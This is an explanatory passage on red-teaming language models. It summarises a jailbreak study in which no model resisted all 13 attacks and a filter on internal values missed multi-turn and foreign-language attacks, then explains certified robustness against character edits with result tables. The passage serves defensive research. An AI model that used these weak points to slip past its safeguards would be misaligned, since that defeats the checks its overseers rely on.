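The main check on a complete language model after training is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The results depend heavily on the attack. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. No model resisted all 13. One model resisted two of the attacks completely, but another attack succeeded against it 68.5% of the time.

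They also tested defences on two smaller models. One defence, which retrains the model, reduced attack success by 23% to 100%, depending on the attack and the model. Another, a filter that examines the model's internal values, blocked most attacks almost entirely but let through many that used several turns of conversation or other languages. As with image perturbations, good results against known attacks are weak evidence that a defence will stop an unforeseen one.

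### Proofs for a few character edits

Proofs exist only for small models and narrow changes, such as swapping words for listed synonyms. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies text classifiers against a limited number of character edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so "cat" and "carts" are two edits apart.

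A single news item may have more than 85,000 texts within one edit of it, which a program can check one by one, but it has billions within two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead adapted Lipschitz certificates to convolutional networks that read one character at a time. The network turns the characters into vectors, so they needed a distance between sequences of vectors. In their distance, inserting or deleting a vector adds its length, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. As with images, multiplying the layers' bounds gives a Lipschitz constant G for the margin. Dividing the margin by G and rounding down gives the certified number of edits, so a margin of 2.4 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

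The training procedure divides each layer's output by its bound, which keeps G at 1 or below. The table shows results for four collections of short texts. The one-edit robust accuracy is exact because the program checked every possible edit.

| Data | Clean | Robust, one edit | Certified, one edit | Attacked, two edits | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
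| Short film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

Computing a certificate took less than 0.02 seconds per text, while checking every edit took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes. Longer texts were easier to certify. The certificates usually understate robustness by a wide margin. The good results for fake news come from only 50 articles.

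The same study compares the built-in limit with a penalty on G, using the short film reviews.

| Training | Clean | Certified | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.1% | 0.0% | 449.6 |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 84.5% | 0.0% | 44.1 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 79.7% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0.1 |
| Built-in limit | 65.6% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that enforcing the limit works better, because the penalty gave either accurate networks with almost no certificates or networks that gave nearly every review the same label. A classifier that always gives the more common label would be right 55.7% of the time and could never change its answer, so the 53.2% is poor. By the same standard, the built-in limit's 10.7% is also poor. The penalty weights tested were ten times apart, and a value between 0.01 and 0.1 might have produced a compromise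 similar to the built-in limit's.

The method does not extend to the transformers behind modern language models. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, and most transformers take tokens as input instead of characters, so a one-character edit can change how the text divides into tokens. Even if researchers solved both problems, a certificate for two edits would not cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request.
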